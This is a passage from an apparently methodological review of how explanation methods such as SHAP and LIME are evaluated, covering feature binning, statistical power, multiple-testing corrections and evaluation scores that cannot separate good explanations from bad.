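$R^2$ also did not show the effect of binning age beforehand. Its median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in all conditions, including the two in which LIME's age coefficient moved beyond its floor. The corresponding check for KernelSHAP is that the attributions add up, which the method guarantees by construction.

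### Larger changes in rank

Patel's experiment follows up *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025), which reports much larger changes in rank. In its opening example, age is the most important feature for one person in the ACS Income data, with an attribution of size 0.99. Dividing age into twelve equal-width bins, with the model fixed, reduces this to 0.37 and moves age to fifth place. The bins are only about six years wide, so binning can't have changed the person's age by much. The attribution probably changed so much because tree-based models, such as the XGBoost classifier in this study, change their output in jumps, and a shift of a few years can cross one.

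Most of the large effects come from experiments in which Hwang, Bell and colleagues trained a new model for each set of bins. Age moved by up to 20 places in the ranking, and it often fell three to five places when it had been the top feature. These changes combine the effect of binning on the explanation with any change in the model itself, which may rely less on age when trained on coarse ages. When Patel retrained a forest on quantile bins in a similar comparison, the changes for both methods were roughly twice as large as with the frozen forest and five bins.

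The length of the ranking also affects how far a feature can move. ACS Income has eight features, so age can move by 20 places only if the ranking counts the yes-or-no columns of the categorical features separately. Many of those columns probably have attributions near zero, so a modest change in age's attribution can move it past many of them at once. Patel's ranking had twelve entries, one for each feature. A maximum over thousands of people is also bound to be larger than a median over 120, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

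In a further experiment, Hwang, Bell and colleagues imagined a lender who wants to hide from an auditor that a model uses age. The lender does not change the model, but searches for bin boundaries that lower age in the ranking. (The paper's formal description conflicts with this account, because it has the model trained on binned data.) The search tried 300 sets of boundaries and had to keep a minimum fidelity, which the paper defines as the share of cases where the attributions still add up to the originally predicted class.

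These boundaries usually lowered age's rank further than equal-width bins did. Fidelity on ACS Income was 88.6% with two bins and about 94.6% with seven. For race, the lender merges categories instead. On a second dataset, about public health insurance, merging the White and Black categories brought the importance of race close to zero, and fidelity was 98%.

By Patel's equivalence, SHAP's attributions describe the model's output for whatever input the explainer receives. In this attack the explainer receives the binned person, so fidelity in effect measures how often that person gets the same predicted class as the real one. A fidelity of 88.6% means that more than one explanation in ten leads to the wrong class. The others lead to the right class but still describe how the model treats a person with an altered age. An auditor would avoid this particular trick by giving the explainer the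 same inputs that the deployed model receives. Hwang, Bell and colleagues recommend that audits cover the data processing as well as the model.

### Earlier experiments on images

Experiments of this kind began earlier for image classifiers. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, changed the settings of several explanation methods, including LIME, on 1,735 photographs and four classifiers. They ran LIME with five random seeds and compared the resulting heatmaps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The average similarity was between 0.56 and 0.71, depending on the classifier. Heatmaps made from 500 altered copies of a photograph also differed from those made from 1,000. Another measure, which compares the edges in two heatmaps, stayed high throughout. Bansal and colleagues suspect this is because LIME colours whole patches, so the patch borders appear in every heatmap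 whatever the attributions are.

They also measured how much each setting affected the insertion score, the area under the insertion curve. Changing the number of patches moved the score 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. But this ratio is for the average score over all 1,735 photographs, and averaging removes most of the random error while leaving any shift the images share.

For a single image, changing only the seed gave the insertion score a standard deviation of about 0.04. If these errors are roughly independent, the average over all images varies by only about 0.001, and 130.5 times that is 0.14. For one image, the number of patches would then matter about three times as much as the seed, which is still a clear difference but far smaller than 130.5 times. Bansal and colleagues similarly noted that average scores hide how much single explanations vary.

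In *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022) varied the number of copies and the number of patches separately on four sets of small images. Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 800 hardly changed how well LIME's linear model matched the classifier on the image itself, but improved the match on nearby altered copies.

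Cutting the image into more patches also improved that match, but repeated runs agreed less with each other. The match improved partly because the test became easier. When the patches are smaller, a copy with a few of them greyed out is closer to the original image, so the linear model has less variation to account for. As with LIME's quartile bins, changing the setting changed what the fit statistic measures.

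### More background rows and agreement with the data

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, raised the background from 500 to 2,000 rows and found no significant change in how well SHAP agreed with the data, which seems to contradict the evidence that more background rows improve SHAP. They were examining the use of SHAP and LIME to draw conclusions about the world, such as what makes customers leave, instead of about the model. They found this practice in 42.5% of the 181 business research papers they reviewed.

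The researchers simulated 81 datasets with known rules for producing the outcome and trained an accurate model on each. They scored the explanations in two ways. Direction alignment measures whether raising or lowering a feature moves its attribution in the same direction as the true outcome. Strength alignment is the rank correlation between the feature importances from explaining the trained model and those from explaining the true rule. For SHAP, a feature's importance is its average absolute attribution over many cases.

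Neither score measures whether two runs agree. Direction alignment can even be independent of the background. If the model adds up separate effects $g_j$ of its features, the attribution of feature $j$ is $g_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $g_j$ over the background rows, and changing the feature by $\delta$ changes the attribution by

$$g_j(x_j+\delta)-g_j(x_j).$$

The background cancels out, so 1, 500 or 2,000 background rows give the same direction. When features interact, a large part of the background error still cancels, but not all of it.

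Strength alignment averages out most of the error. For a linear model and a normally distributed feature, a mean estimated from 500 rows is typically off by 0.045 standard deviations. This makes attributions larger for people on one side of the average and smaller for people on the other, so the feature's average absolute attribution changes by less than 1%, which will rarely alter the ranking.

Both scores also include the difference between the trained model and the true rule, which adding background rows cannot reduce. Wang and colleagues found that equally accurate models often ranked the same features differently. In one dataset, a feature ranked first for one model and eleventh for another. If such differences dominate the scores, halving an already small sampling error will have no visible effect.

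The test could have missed a modest improvement. It compared 81 scores with 81 others without pairing the results from the same dataset. With that many scores, a difference has to be about 0.44 standard deviations across datasets for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Most users also start with far fewer than 500 rows, so their sampling error is larger.

Their experiments with LIME are harder to interpret. In one, they raised the number of copies and the kernel width to 10,000 together. Strength alignment improved and direction alignment got worse, but the separate effect of each change is unknown. In another, they averaged explanations over several seeds. Both scores improved according to the main text, but direction alignment fell according to the appendix.

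The SHAP result suggests that someone who wants a general ranking of features, and already has 500 background rows, should worry more about the choice of model than about adding rows. This does not apply to explanations of single decisions. In the earlier example, where the true attributions of two flags differ by 0.05, a run with 500 rows puts the flags in the wrong order about 13% of the time, compared with about 1% for a run with 2,000 rows. An applicant who asks for the main reason behind a refusal would benefit from the additional rows, even if the average agreement with the data stayed the same.

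## Evaluations with too few cases

An evaluation can miss a real difference between explanations because it covers too few cases. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. An evaluation is underpowered when this probability is low for the effects it is meant to detect, so a negative result is weak evidence that those effects are absent. Faithfulness scores that correlate attributions with measured effects are especially likely to be underpowered because each feature counts as one case, and there are often few features.

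### Power of a rank correlation

Suppose an evaluator has attributions and measured effects for $n$ features and computes a correlation $r$ between them. Fisher's approximation converts $r$ into

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

which varies roughly normally around its true value with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. With 20 features the standard error is 0.243. If the true correlation is zero, 95% of samples therefore give a $z$ within 0.475 of zero, which corresponds to correlations between −0.44 and 0.44. With 116 features the range is −0.18 to 0.18.

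A true correlation of 0.25 has a $z$ of 0.255, and the chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level is about

$$\Phi\!\left(0.255\sqrt{n-3}-1.96\right).$$

For 20 features this is $\Phi(-0.91)$, or 18%. Reaching 80% takes

$$n=3+\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{0.255}\right)^2\approx 124$$

features. (The error of a rank correlation is about 3% larger than this approximation implies, which raises the number to about 131.)

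| Features | 95% range if the true correlation is 0 | Chance of detecting 0.25 | Smallest correlation detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.44 | 18% | 0.59 |
| 30 | ±0.36 | 26% | 0.49 |
| 50 | ±0.28 | 42% | 0.39 |
| 116 | ±0.18 | 77% | 0.26 |
| 500 | ±0.09 | over 99% | 0.13 |

### Twenty features against 116

Xie and Al-Moubayed ran the same comparison with 20 features and with 116, and the sign of the result changed. They tested SHAP on features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from GPT-2 Small's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite that activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, which in this case had 32,768 entries. Each entry is called a feature, and its activation is how strongly it is present.

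They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. One probe was linear and the other was a neural network. They computed SHAP attributions for each probe and averaged them over 2,000 sentences, which gave one number per feature. Then they steered each feature by raising its activation at every position in the sentence, and recorded how far GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moved. As in the first section, the importance correlation uses absolute values and the direction correlation uses signed values. Only 116 features qualified, because each needed a nonzero weight in the linear probe and had to be active in at least 5% of the validation sentences.

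| SHAP's correlation with steering effects | 20 random features | All 116 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance, linear probe | −0.083 | +0.241 |
| Importance, neural probe | −0.298 | +0.210 |
| Direction, linear probe | +0.119 | +0.034 |
| Direction, neural probe | +0.003 | −0.005 |

On their own, the two negative correlations in the 20-feature column don't show that SHAP ranks features slightly backwards. The 95% interval around −0.083 runs from −0.51 to 0.37, and the one around −0.298 runs from −0.65 to 0.17, so neither result rules out a modest positive correlation. The two results also don't confirm each other, because the effect of steering a feature in GPT-2 does not depend on the probe.

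Xie and Al-Moubayed recognise this and treat the 116-feature run as their main result. The interval for 20 features covers a bit less than half of the range from −1 to 1, so they overstate the problem a little when they write that it covers most of that range.

Even 116 features are too few for precise estimates. The importance correlation for the linear probe has an interval from 0.06 to 0.41, so SHAP could be nearly useless here or moderately informative. For the neural probe, the correlation of +0.210 would be significant as a single test but is not after a correction for the seven tests run on that probe. Steering only the last position, the one that the attributions describe, raised the correlation to the 0.279 given in the first section. That increase of 0.07 is less than one standard error, but it was enough to make the result significant after the correction. The direction results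 near zero don't show that SHAP gets no directions right, because the interval for the linear probe extends to 0.21.

The choice of the 20 features also matters. When Xie and Al-Moubayed took the 20 features with the largest positive SHAP attributions, the importance correlation was +0.771 (p = 0.0001) for the neural probe and +0.158 for the linear probe. The neural probe's correlation is probably not due to chance, but it describes only those 20 features.

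### Ten draws from one pool

Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the random draw of 20 features with ten seeds to see how much the choice of features mattered. None of the 80 individual correlations for the linear probe or the 70 for the neural probe remained significant after a correction across all draws. They count this among the study's negative results.

The same sweep also gave these averages for SHAP:

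| | Mean of ten draws | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Importance, linear probe | +0.264 | 0.149 to 0.382 |
| Importance, neural probe | +0.189 | 0.024 to 0.342 |
| Direction, linear probe | −0.022 | −0.155 to 0.125 |
| Direction, neural probe | −0.064 | −0.154 to 0.020 |

The average importance correlation for the linear probe is clearly positive, although no single draw passed. This is possible because the individual tests had almost no chance of passing. With 70 tests and no other small p-values, a correlation over 20 features has to reach about 0.7 to pass. If the true correlation is 0.25, only about 1% of draws reach that threshold, so a long run of failures is expected whether or not the effect exists.

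A signed-rank test on ten values with a positive average gives the reported p-value of 0.0039 only if exactly one value is negative and it is the smallest in absolute value. All ten draws had a correlation of at least 0.083 in absolute value, so the published first draw of −0.083 was apparently the only negative one.

The ten draws are not ten separate replications, though. Two draws of 20 from a pool of 116 share three or four features on average, and ten draws together cover about 98 different features, many of them several times. All draws also use the same probe, dictionary and measured effects. A thousand draws would shrink the interval around the mean to about ±0.01, but that interval would apply only to this pool. The evidence about features outside the pool would still come from 116 features, and its interval would still be 0.06 to 0.41. The spread between draws is consistent with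 random selection from the pool, which predicts a standard deviation of about 0.21, compared with 0.184 for the linear probe's draws.

### What counts as a case

The independent unit is what an evaluator needs to collect more of to learn about new cases. In a correlation across features, that unit is the feature. With 20,000 sentences instead of 2,000, Xie and Al-Moubayed would have estimated each attribution and effect more precisely, but their correlation would still have had 116 points.

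Using more sentences helps only by reducing random error in the measured effects. This error multiplies a correlation by roughly $\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is the share of the variance in the measured effects that reflects real differences between features. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) switched off single sparse-autoencoder features in two of Google's Gemma language models and measured the effect at up to six positions in the text. The choice of position accounted for 67.4% of the variance in the measured effects. If an evaluator measured each feature at only one position, $R$ would be at most about 0.33, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as 0.14, and detecting it with 80% power would take around 380 features. Averaging over many sentences, as Xie and Al-Moubayed did, removes most of this loss.

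The unit that counts as a case depends on the claim. In another part of their study, Xie and Al-Moubayed computed a separate correlation within each of 100 sentences to compare attributions for that sentence with attributions averaged over the data. Each sentence supplies one value in that analysis, so adding sentences does add cases.

Studies with human judges can collect many ratings but cover few cases. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested whether automatic quality scores for counterfactual explanations agree with people's opinions. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have altered the prediction. They collected 2,004 sets of ratings from 167 people, then averaged the ratings for each explanation and correlated the averages with the scores. The number of cases was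 therefore the number of explanations, which was 30 for each of two datasets and 25 for the third, where the software had found no other valid ones.

Unusually, they published a power analysis. They report 80% power to detect correlations of at least 0.50, which is correct for 30 explanations, but with 25 the power is about 73%. They argue that this is enough because a score that could stand in for human judgement would have to correlate strongly with it. That is a fair defence for that purpose, but the conclusion is limited because a correlation of 0.30 would go undetected in almost two out of three samples of 30.

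They might have had more statistical power if they had spread the same number of ratings over more explanations. Suppose that only 10% of the variance in a single rating reflects the explanation, and that the true correlation is 0.30. With 720 ratings, 30 explanations rated 24 times each give a power of 27%, and 90 explanations rated eight times each give 50%. The second design has more power because it includes three times as many explanations, even though the average rating for each is noisier.

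### Reruns and clustered resampling

Reruns of an explainer add rows to a table without adding cases. Patel ran LIME five times for each of 120 people, which makes 600 rows per condition. If the correlation between two rows for the same person is $c$ and each person has $m$ rows, the variance of an average is

$$1+(m-1)c$$

times as large as it would be for independent rows. With $m=5$ and $c=0.9$ the factor is 4.6, so the 600 rows are worth about 130 independent ones. An analyst who ignored this would report an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

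Patel avoided the problem by using each person's median over the reruns as their single value, and calculated intervals by clustered resampling. This method draws 120 times at random from the 120 people, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. The sample includes all of a person's rows each time they are drawn. The analyst recomputes the statistic on this sample, repeats the procedure 2,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

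The same approach works when one case produces several tests. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), on how faithfully language models explain their own answers, applies several changes to each original example and resamples whole examples. Some of its scores are correlations, for which no simple formula accounts for clusters. However, it uses only 100 resamples, so two or three values at each end determine its intervals. A few thousand would take very little extra computation, because resampling requires no further runs of the model.

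Resampling can also supply a noise floor for the choice of test cases, much as Patel's reruns did for the choice of seed. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does this for circuits, small parts of a network that are supposed to carry out a particular task. It uses test sets of 200 prompts, draws 2,000 pairs of resamples from each and records how far the two faithfulness estimates in a pair lie apart. The floor is the 95th percentile of these distances. If faithfulness were a plain average with a standard deviation of 0.3 between prompts, the floor would be

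$$1.96\times\sqrt2\times\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{200}}\approx 0.06,$$

and a smaller difference between two circuits could come from the choice of prompts alone.

Resampling cannot make up for cases that nobody collected. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), another evaluation of language models' explanations, used 30 questions per dataset because of the cost and reports that its results were fairly robust with as few as 15. But the smaller samples came from the same 30 questions, so if those happen to be unusually easy to explain, the smaller samples will be too, and all the results will agree.

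Noël points out that psychologists of language faced this problem decades ago. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticised studies that tested a sample of words on a sample of people but accounted for chance only in the choice of people. Later work in that field treats both the words and the people as samples. A claim that an explanation method is faithful for new sentences and new features likewise needs to treat both as samples, and the smaller sample usually limits how well the evidence can support the claim.

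### Comparing two methods on the same inputs

Many evaluations score two explanation methods on the same inputs and compare the averages. The relevant quantity is then the difference between the two scores for each input. If these differences have a standard deviation $s$ and the true average gap is $\delta$, 80% power takes

$$n=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

inputs. For a gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.15 this comes to about 442. With 100 inputs the power is 27%, and halving the gap to 0.01 raises the requirement to nearly 1,800.

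Testing both methods on the same inputs greatly reduces the number of inputs needed. Suppose each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the two scores for the same input have a correlation of 0.82. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.15. If the evaluator instead tested each method on its own set of inputs, each method would need about 2,450. Calculating the number of paired inputs requires the standard deviation of the differences rather than that of each method's scores, but papers rarely report it.

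In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) compared their heatmap method for image classifiers with five others. They sampled 1,000 images per classifier and kept those it classified correctly. For each method, they removed the 5% of pixels with the highest attributions and measured the drop in the classifier's confidence. CASE's average drop differed from every other method's by less than 0.04, while the drops for individual images had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3.

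Many of the comparisons were not significant, and Williamson and colleagues describe the methods in those cases as comparable. Whether that follows depends on the interval, which one can work out from the gap and the p-value:

| CASE compared with Grad-CAM | Gap | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet classifier | 0.005 | 0.37 | −0.006 to 0.016 |
| ConvNeXt classifier | 0.013 | 0.35 | −0.015 to 0.041 |

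If a gap of 0.02 is the smallest that matters, the ResNet result rules it out and the ConvNeXt result does not, although the p-values are almost the same. (For a third classifier, VGG, the text lists Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE, but the numbers in the paper's own table have CASE ahead.)

### Many tests at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive in one out of twenty cases where there is no effect. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon into a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that appeared active because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper repeats the exercise with an untrained language model with random weights. Several components of the model's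 activity across its layers had statistically significant correlations with the sentiment of 300 film reviews.

Two common methods correct for this. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive. It sorts the $m$ p-values, compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and accepts the results with the $k$ smallest p-values.

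The choice of correction can change a paper's conclusions. Williamson and colleagues made 20 comparisons between CASE and the other methods and report the uncorrected p-values. Five are below 0.05: two below 0.0001, then 0.0057, 0.0065 and 0.0099. All five remain significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, but only the two smallest do under Holm's method, because the third would have to be below 0.0028. The three results that lose significance under Holm's method include CASE's two significant wins on ConvNeXt.

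Patel used Holm's method because it remains valid when the tests depend on each other, as they do when the same 120 people take part in every condition. Xie and Al-Moubayed used Benjamini–Hochberg. *ICE* (2026), a framework for evaluating explanations of language models, also uses it, but accepts an expected 10% of false positives among the significant results instead of 5%.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces power, which an evaluator has to allow for when choosing the number of cases. Detecting a correlation of 0.25 with 80% power takes about 124 features without correction, but about 189 if the correlation has to pass the strictest of six Holm thresholds. Running fewer tests, chosen in advance, is often an easier way to preserve power than adding cases.

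### Exaggerated effects

Small evaluations also distort the effects they detect. With 20 features, a correlation must exceed 0.44 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.25, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 78% too high, and these estimates average about 0.54. With 116 features, the average significant estimate is about 0.28. If the true correlation is only 0.1, about one in eight significant results with 20 features has the wrong sign.

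Xie and Al-Moubayed's results for the first draw of 20 features contain a likely example. Of 22 correlations, one had a p-value below 0.05, about as many as chance alone would produce. That correlation, +0.448, was for the direction of the linear probe's own weights when features were switched off. When features were steered instead, the same weights gave −0.011 on the same draw. The weights do seem to carry some information about direction, since the correlation under steering was +0.356 across all 116 features. But a reader with only the 20-feature table could not have told the +0.448 from a false positive, and would probably have trusted its size too much.

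Noël reports a similar experience in his own project. Every mechanism he had established on 96 text sequences and later tested on 384 disappeared, although each had been significant, had held up in subsets of the data and had a plausible explanation. The subsets shared whatever was unusual about the original 96 sequences, so agreement between them was not a replication. Exaggeration may not be the only reason the mechanisms disappeared. Noël's original procedure measured each feature at the position where it was most active, and more text offers more positions to choose from, so the additional data also changed what he was measuring.

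### How many cases published evaluations use

No one seems to have systematically counted how many inputs published evaluations of SHAP and LIME explain. The number varies widely among studies of repeated runs. Kelodjou and colleagues tested ten credit-card cases, Conti and colleagues used 50 cases from their datasets, and the LEAF study used 100. In a paired comparison, the smallest average gap detectable with $n$ cases at 80% power is $2.8/\sqrt n$ standard deviations of the differences. This is 0.26 for Patel's 120 cases, 0.28 for 100, 0.40 for 50, and about one standard deviation for ten.

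*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) is the closest thing to an audit of small evaluations, though it counts participants rather than explained inputs. It found 21 quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants, only six of which named the sample size as a limitation. A study with 16 participants can detect a difference between two explanations only if it is at least 0.7 standard deviations, even when everyone rates both.

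Reporting standards have begun to cover sample size. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for documenting AI evaluations, includes questions about how evaluators chose the sample size and number of runs, which effects they could have detected, how they handled multiple comparisons, and whether their cases were independent.

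## Evaluations whose score cannot separate good explanations from bad

Adding more cases does not help when an evaluation would give good and bad explanations the same score. Such an evaluation is degenerate, meaning that its design largely determines the result, regardless of the explanations' quality. The results can still look convincing, with narrow confidence intervals and tiny p-values, because the design leaves little variation between cases.

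### Methods that are identical by algebra

Comparing several explanation methods on a linear model can amount to testing one method several times. Let the model be $f(x)=b+\sum_j w_jx_j$, and let $\mu_j$ be the mean of feature $j$ over the background data. Adding feature $j$ to a coalition changes the average output by $w_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, whichever features are already there. The Shapley value is the average of these changes, so it is also $w_j(x_j-\mu_j)$.

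Integrated Gradients, a method for models whose slopes the software can compute, follows a straight line from a baseline input to $x$ and averages the slope along the way. With the background mean as the baseline, its attribution is

$$(x_j-\mu_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(\mu+t(x-\mu)\bigr)\,dt = w_j(x_j-\mu_j),$$

because the slope of a linear model is $w_j$ everywhere. Gradient times input multiplies the slope at $x$ by the distance from the baseline, which gives the same number again. In the linear income model from the first section, all three methods give 0.20 to an applicant on 80 thousand euros. With a baseline of zero instead of the mean, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input would both give 0.40.

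Xie and Al-Moubayed used the background mean, so SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input produced the same attributions for their linear probe to within a millionth. They use this agreement to check their code, which is a good use for it. In their results table, however, they count each method separately and report that four of eight tests on the linear probe remained significant after correction. Three of the four are the same importance correlation of 0.256, listed once for each method. The other is the direction correlation of the probe's own weights, 0.410. They give the correct count, two of four, in their discussion section.

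The duplicates did not change which results survived the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, because it multiplies the importance p-value by 2 either way (8/4 with the copies, 4/2 without them). But a reader who sees three methods succeed may count them as three separate pieces of evidence. Computing the largest difference between the methods' attributions before scoring them prevents this mistake.

The neural probe is not linear, so the methods can differ on it, and the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. SHAP and Integrated Gradients passed the importance test with almost the same score (0.279 and 0.278). The two results are separate, but neither replicates the other, because they share features and measured effects.

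### Averages that cancel out

The linear formula also reveals a problem with the direction scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the signed attributions over 2,000 sentences, so the global attribution of feature $j$ is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar x_j-\mu_j),$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's mean over those sentences and $\mu_j$ its mean over the 100 background sentences. Both sets are random draws from the same collection of film reviews. The two means therefore estimate the same quantity, and their expected difference is zero. What remains is mostly the sampling error of the background, and its sign is random.

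SHAP's global direction correlation would therefore be near zero on average even if SHAP got the direction right in every sentence. The reported value was −0.054, compared with 0.410 for the raw weights, which lack the random factor. The problem also affects nonlinear models. Swapping the explained row and the background row reverses the sign of every Shapley value, so signed averages cancel for any model if both rows come from the same distribution.

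The importance scores are less affected, because the size of $\Phi_j$ still grows with the weight and with how much the feature varies. Averaging absolute attributions would remove the random factor from these scores. An evaluator can check direction by comparing attributions with effects one sentence at a time.

### Features whose removal changes nothing

Switching off a feature that is already off has no effect, and a score that includes many such features mainly tests whether an explanation knows which features are on. Suppose an evaluator removes six features from a sentence:

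| Feature | Active | Effect of removal | Local attribution | Global attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 3 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| B | yes | 2 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| C | yes | 1 | 0.60 | 0.1 |
| D | no | 0 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| E | no | 0 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| F | no | 0 | 0.01 | 0.4 |

The local attributions for this sentence put the three active features in exactly the wrong order. Their rank correlation with the effects is still +0.70, because the inactive features have small attributions and no effect. The global attributions put the active features in the right order, but their rank correlation with the effects is −0.70.

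Xie and Al-Moubayed recognised this problem in their own comparison. For each of 100 sentences, they combined the 20 features with the largest local SHAP values and the 20 with the largest global ones. They then switched the features off one at a time, first counting all of them and then only the active ones. The average importance correlations were:

| Probe | Features compared | Local SHAP | Global SHAP | Local lead |
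|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | all | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.682 |
| Linear | active only | 0.202 | 0.285 | −0.083 |
| Neural | all | 0.345 | −0.223 | 0.568 |
| Neural | active only | 0.077 | 0.371 | −0.295 |

With all features included, local SHAP did better than global SHAP in every sentence for both probes. With only active features, it did better in 42% of sentences for the linear probe, and the remaining difference was not significant (p = 0.066). For the neural probe, global SHAP was clearly better.

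The share of active features in a sentence explained only 2% of the variation in local SHAP's lead for the linear probe and 8% for the neural one. Inactive features can still inflate the lead despite these low figures. If most sentences have a similar share of inactive features, the lead is inflated by a similar amount in each, which leaves little variation to explain. The comparison restricted to active features is therefore the better test. Local SHAP does measure more than activation, since its importance correlation was still 0.184 for the linear probe and 0.150 for the neural one after controlling for how strongly each feature was active.

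Local SHAP still scored higher than global SHAP on direction when the comparison was restricted to active features, and Xie and Al-Moubayed count this among their two main positive findings. For the linear probe, the correlation was 0.144 for local SHAP and −0.311 for global SHAP, a difference of 0.455. Most of that difference comes from the negative global score, and the signs of the global attributions are largely random. The same globally ranked features also recur across sentences with the same signs, so the 100 sentences are not independent tests of them. Local SHAP's own correlation of 0.144 is therefore better evidence about local SHAP than the difference is.

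In tabular data, removing a feature also has no effect when the applicant's value already equals the replacement value. For example, if the replacement for "number of late payments" is zero, removing that feature doesn't change the prediction for an applicant with no late payments. Counting the effects that are exactly zero is a quick way to find the problem.

The order in which software places tied values can also produce spurious results. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) describes this problem in a measure of calibration error, which groups predictions into bins with equal numbers of images and compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies in each bin. If half of the images are fake, a detector that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated and should have an error of 0. But the software put tied predictions into bins in file order. All the real images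 were listed first, so each bin held only real or only fake images, and the calibration error came out as 0.5. Biswas withdrew two earlier findings because of this. Software that ranks tied attributions in column order could cause a similar problem. Shuffling the columns and recomputing the score would reveal it.

### Flat scores

A score that stays the same however many features the evaluator removes may look like a failed test, but its meaning depends on how the test defines it. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, trained classifiers to predict the level of malnutrition in regions of Madagascar from 83 features. They replaced the $k$ highest-ranked features with their means and computed

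$$F_k = 1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|},$$

leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They call this fidelity. The averages included:

| Model and method | 3 removed | 10 removed | 41 removed | 82 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.703 | 0.735 |
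| Neural network, LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.773 | 0.734 |

By this formula, a fidelity near 1 means removing the features barely changed the prediction. The paper's text states the opposite, that a value near 1 indicates a noticeable shift. Ralinirina and colleagues therefore read LIME's 0.984 for the neural network as evidence that the three features LIME ranked highest are important. The formula implies that removing them changed the prediction by only 1.6%, compared with 16% for SHAP's top three.

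The mistake affects the overall trust score, which is the average of fidelity and a measure of robustness to small changes in the input. For the neural network, LIME has a trust score of 0.812 and SHAP has 0.729. Replacing fidelity with 1 minus fidelity, so that larger changes count as better, changes the scores to 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP, which puts SHAP ahead. The published fidelity score would be perfect for an explanation that lists only features the model ignores.

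The last column cannot test a ranking, because once every feature has been replaced with its mean, the input is the same regardless of the order in which the evaluator removed them. With 82 of 83 features removed, two explanations can differ only in which feature remains. At this level, the SHAP and LIME scores agree to within 0.001 for all six models in the study. Averaging this level with the others only shrinks the measured differences between the methods.

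XGBoost's flat line needs a different explanation, because it is already flat at three features. Its fidelity of 0.620 means that the output changed by an average of 38%, so some predictions moved a lot. This conflicts with the explanation from Ralinirina and colleagues, who attribute the flat line to overconfidence. They argue that when the output is always close to 0 or 1, any removal shifts it by about the same fraction, but if the output stayed close to 1 after a removal, fidelity would also be close to 1.

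One possibility is that the model relies on very few features and both methods rank them in the top three. The inputs include official malnutrition phases and child stunting rates, either of which could nearly determine the outcome. Replacing such a feature would cause the entire drop in fidelity, and removing more features would not lower it further. The flat line would then indicate a correct explanation. Removing the three lowest-ranked features instead would help show whether this is the case. If fidelity stayed near 1, the ranking would be informative, and if it fell to 0.620 again, the score would be insensitive to the ranking.

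Some of the SHAP explanations for XGBoost were zero for every feature. This suggests that the explained output hardly varies, as might happen for the class with only three cases. Ralinirina and colleagues again attribute the zeros to the model's confidence, but SHAP attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. If a model is 99% sure of a class that makes up 45% of the data, the attributions should add up to about 0.54.

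These empty explanations can also raise the robustness score. To avoid dividing by zero, the software adds a tiny constant to each attribution and rescales them to sum to 1, which turns an all-zero explanation into equal shares for all features. If the explanation is also empty after a small change to the input, the two explanations match perfectly. XGBoost with SHAP had the highest robustness of any combination, 0.978.

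### Saturated outputs

When a probability is close to 0 or 1, a large change in the evidence can barely move it. Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, do not level off near these extremes. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives the example of a medical note with two alarming findings, each nearly enough to make a case urgent. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The same drop of 1.7 in log-odds would lower a probability of 0.70 to 0.30. A score based on probabilities would make the finding look almost irrelevant in the first case and decisive in the second.

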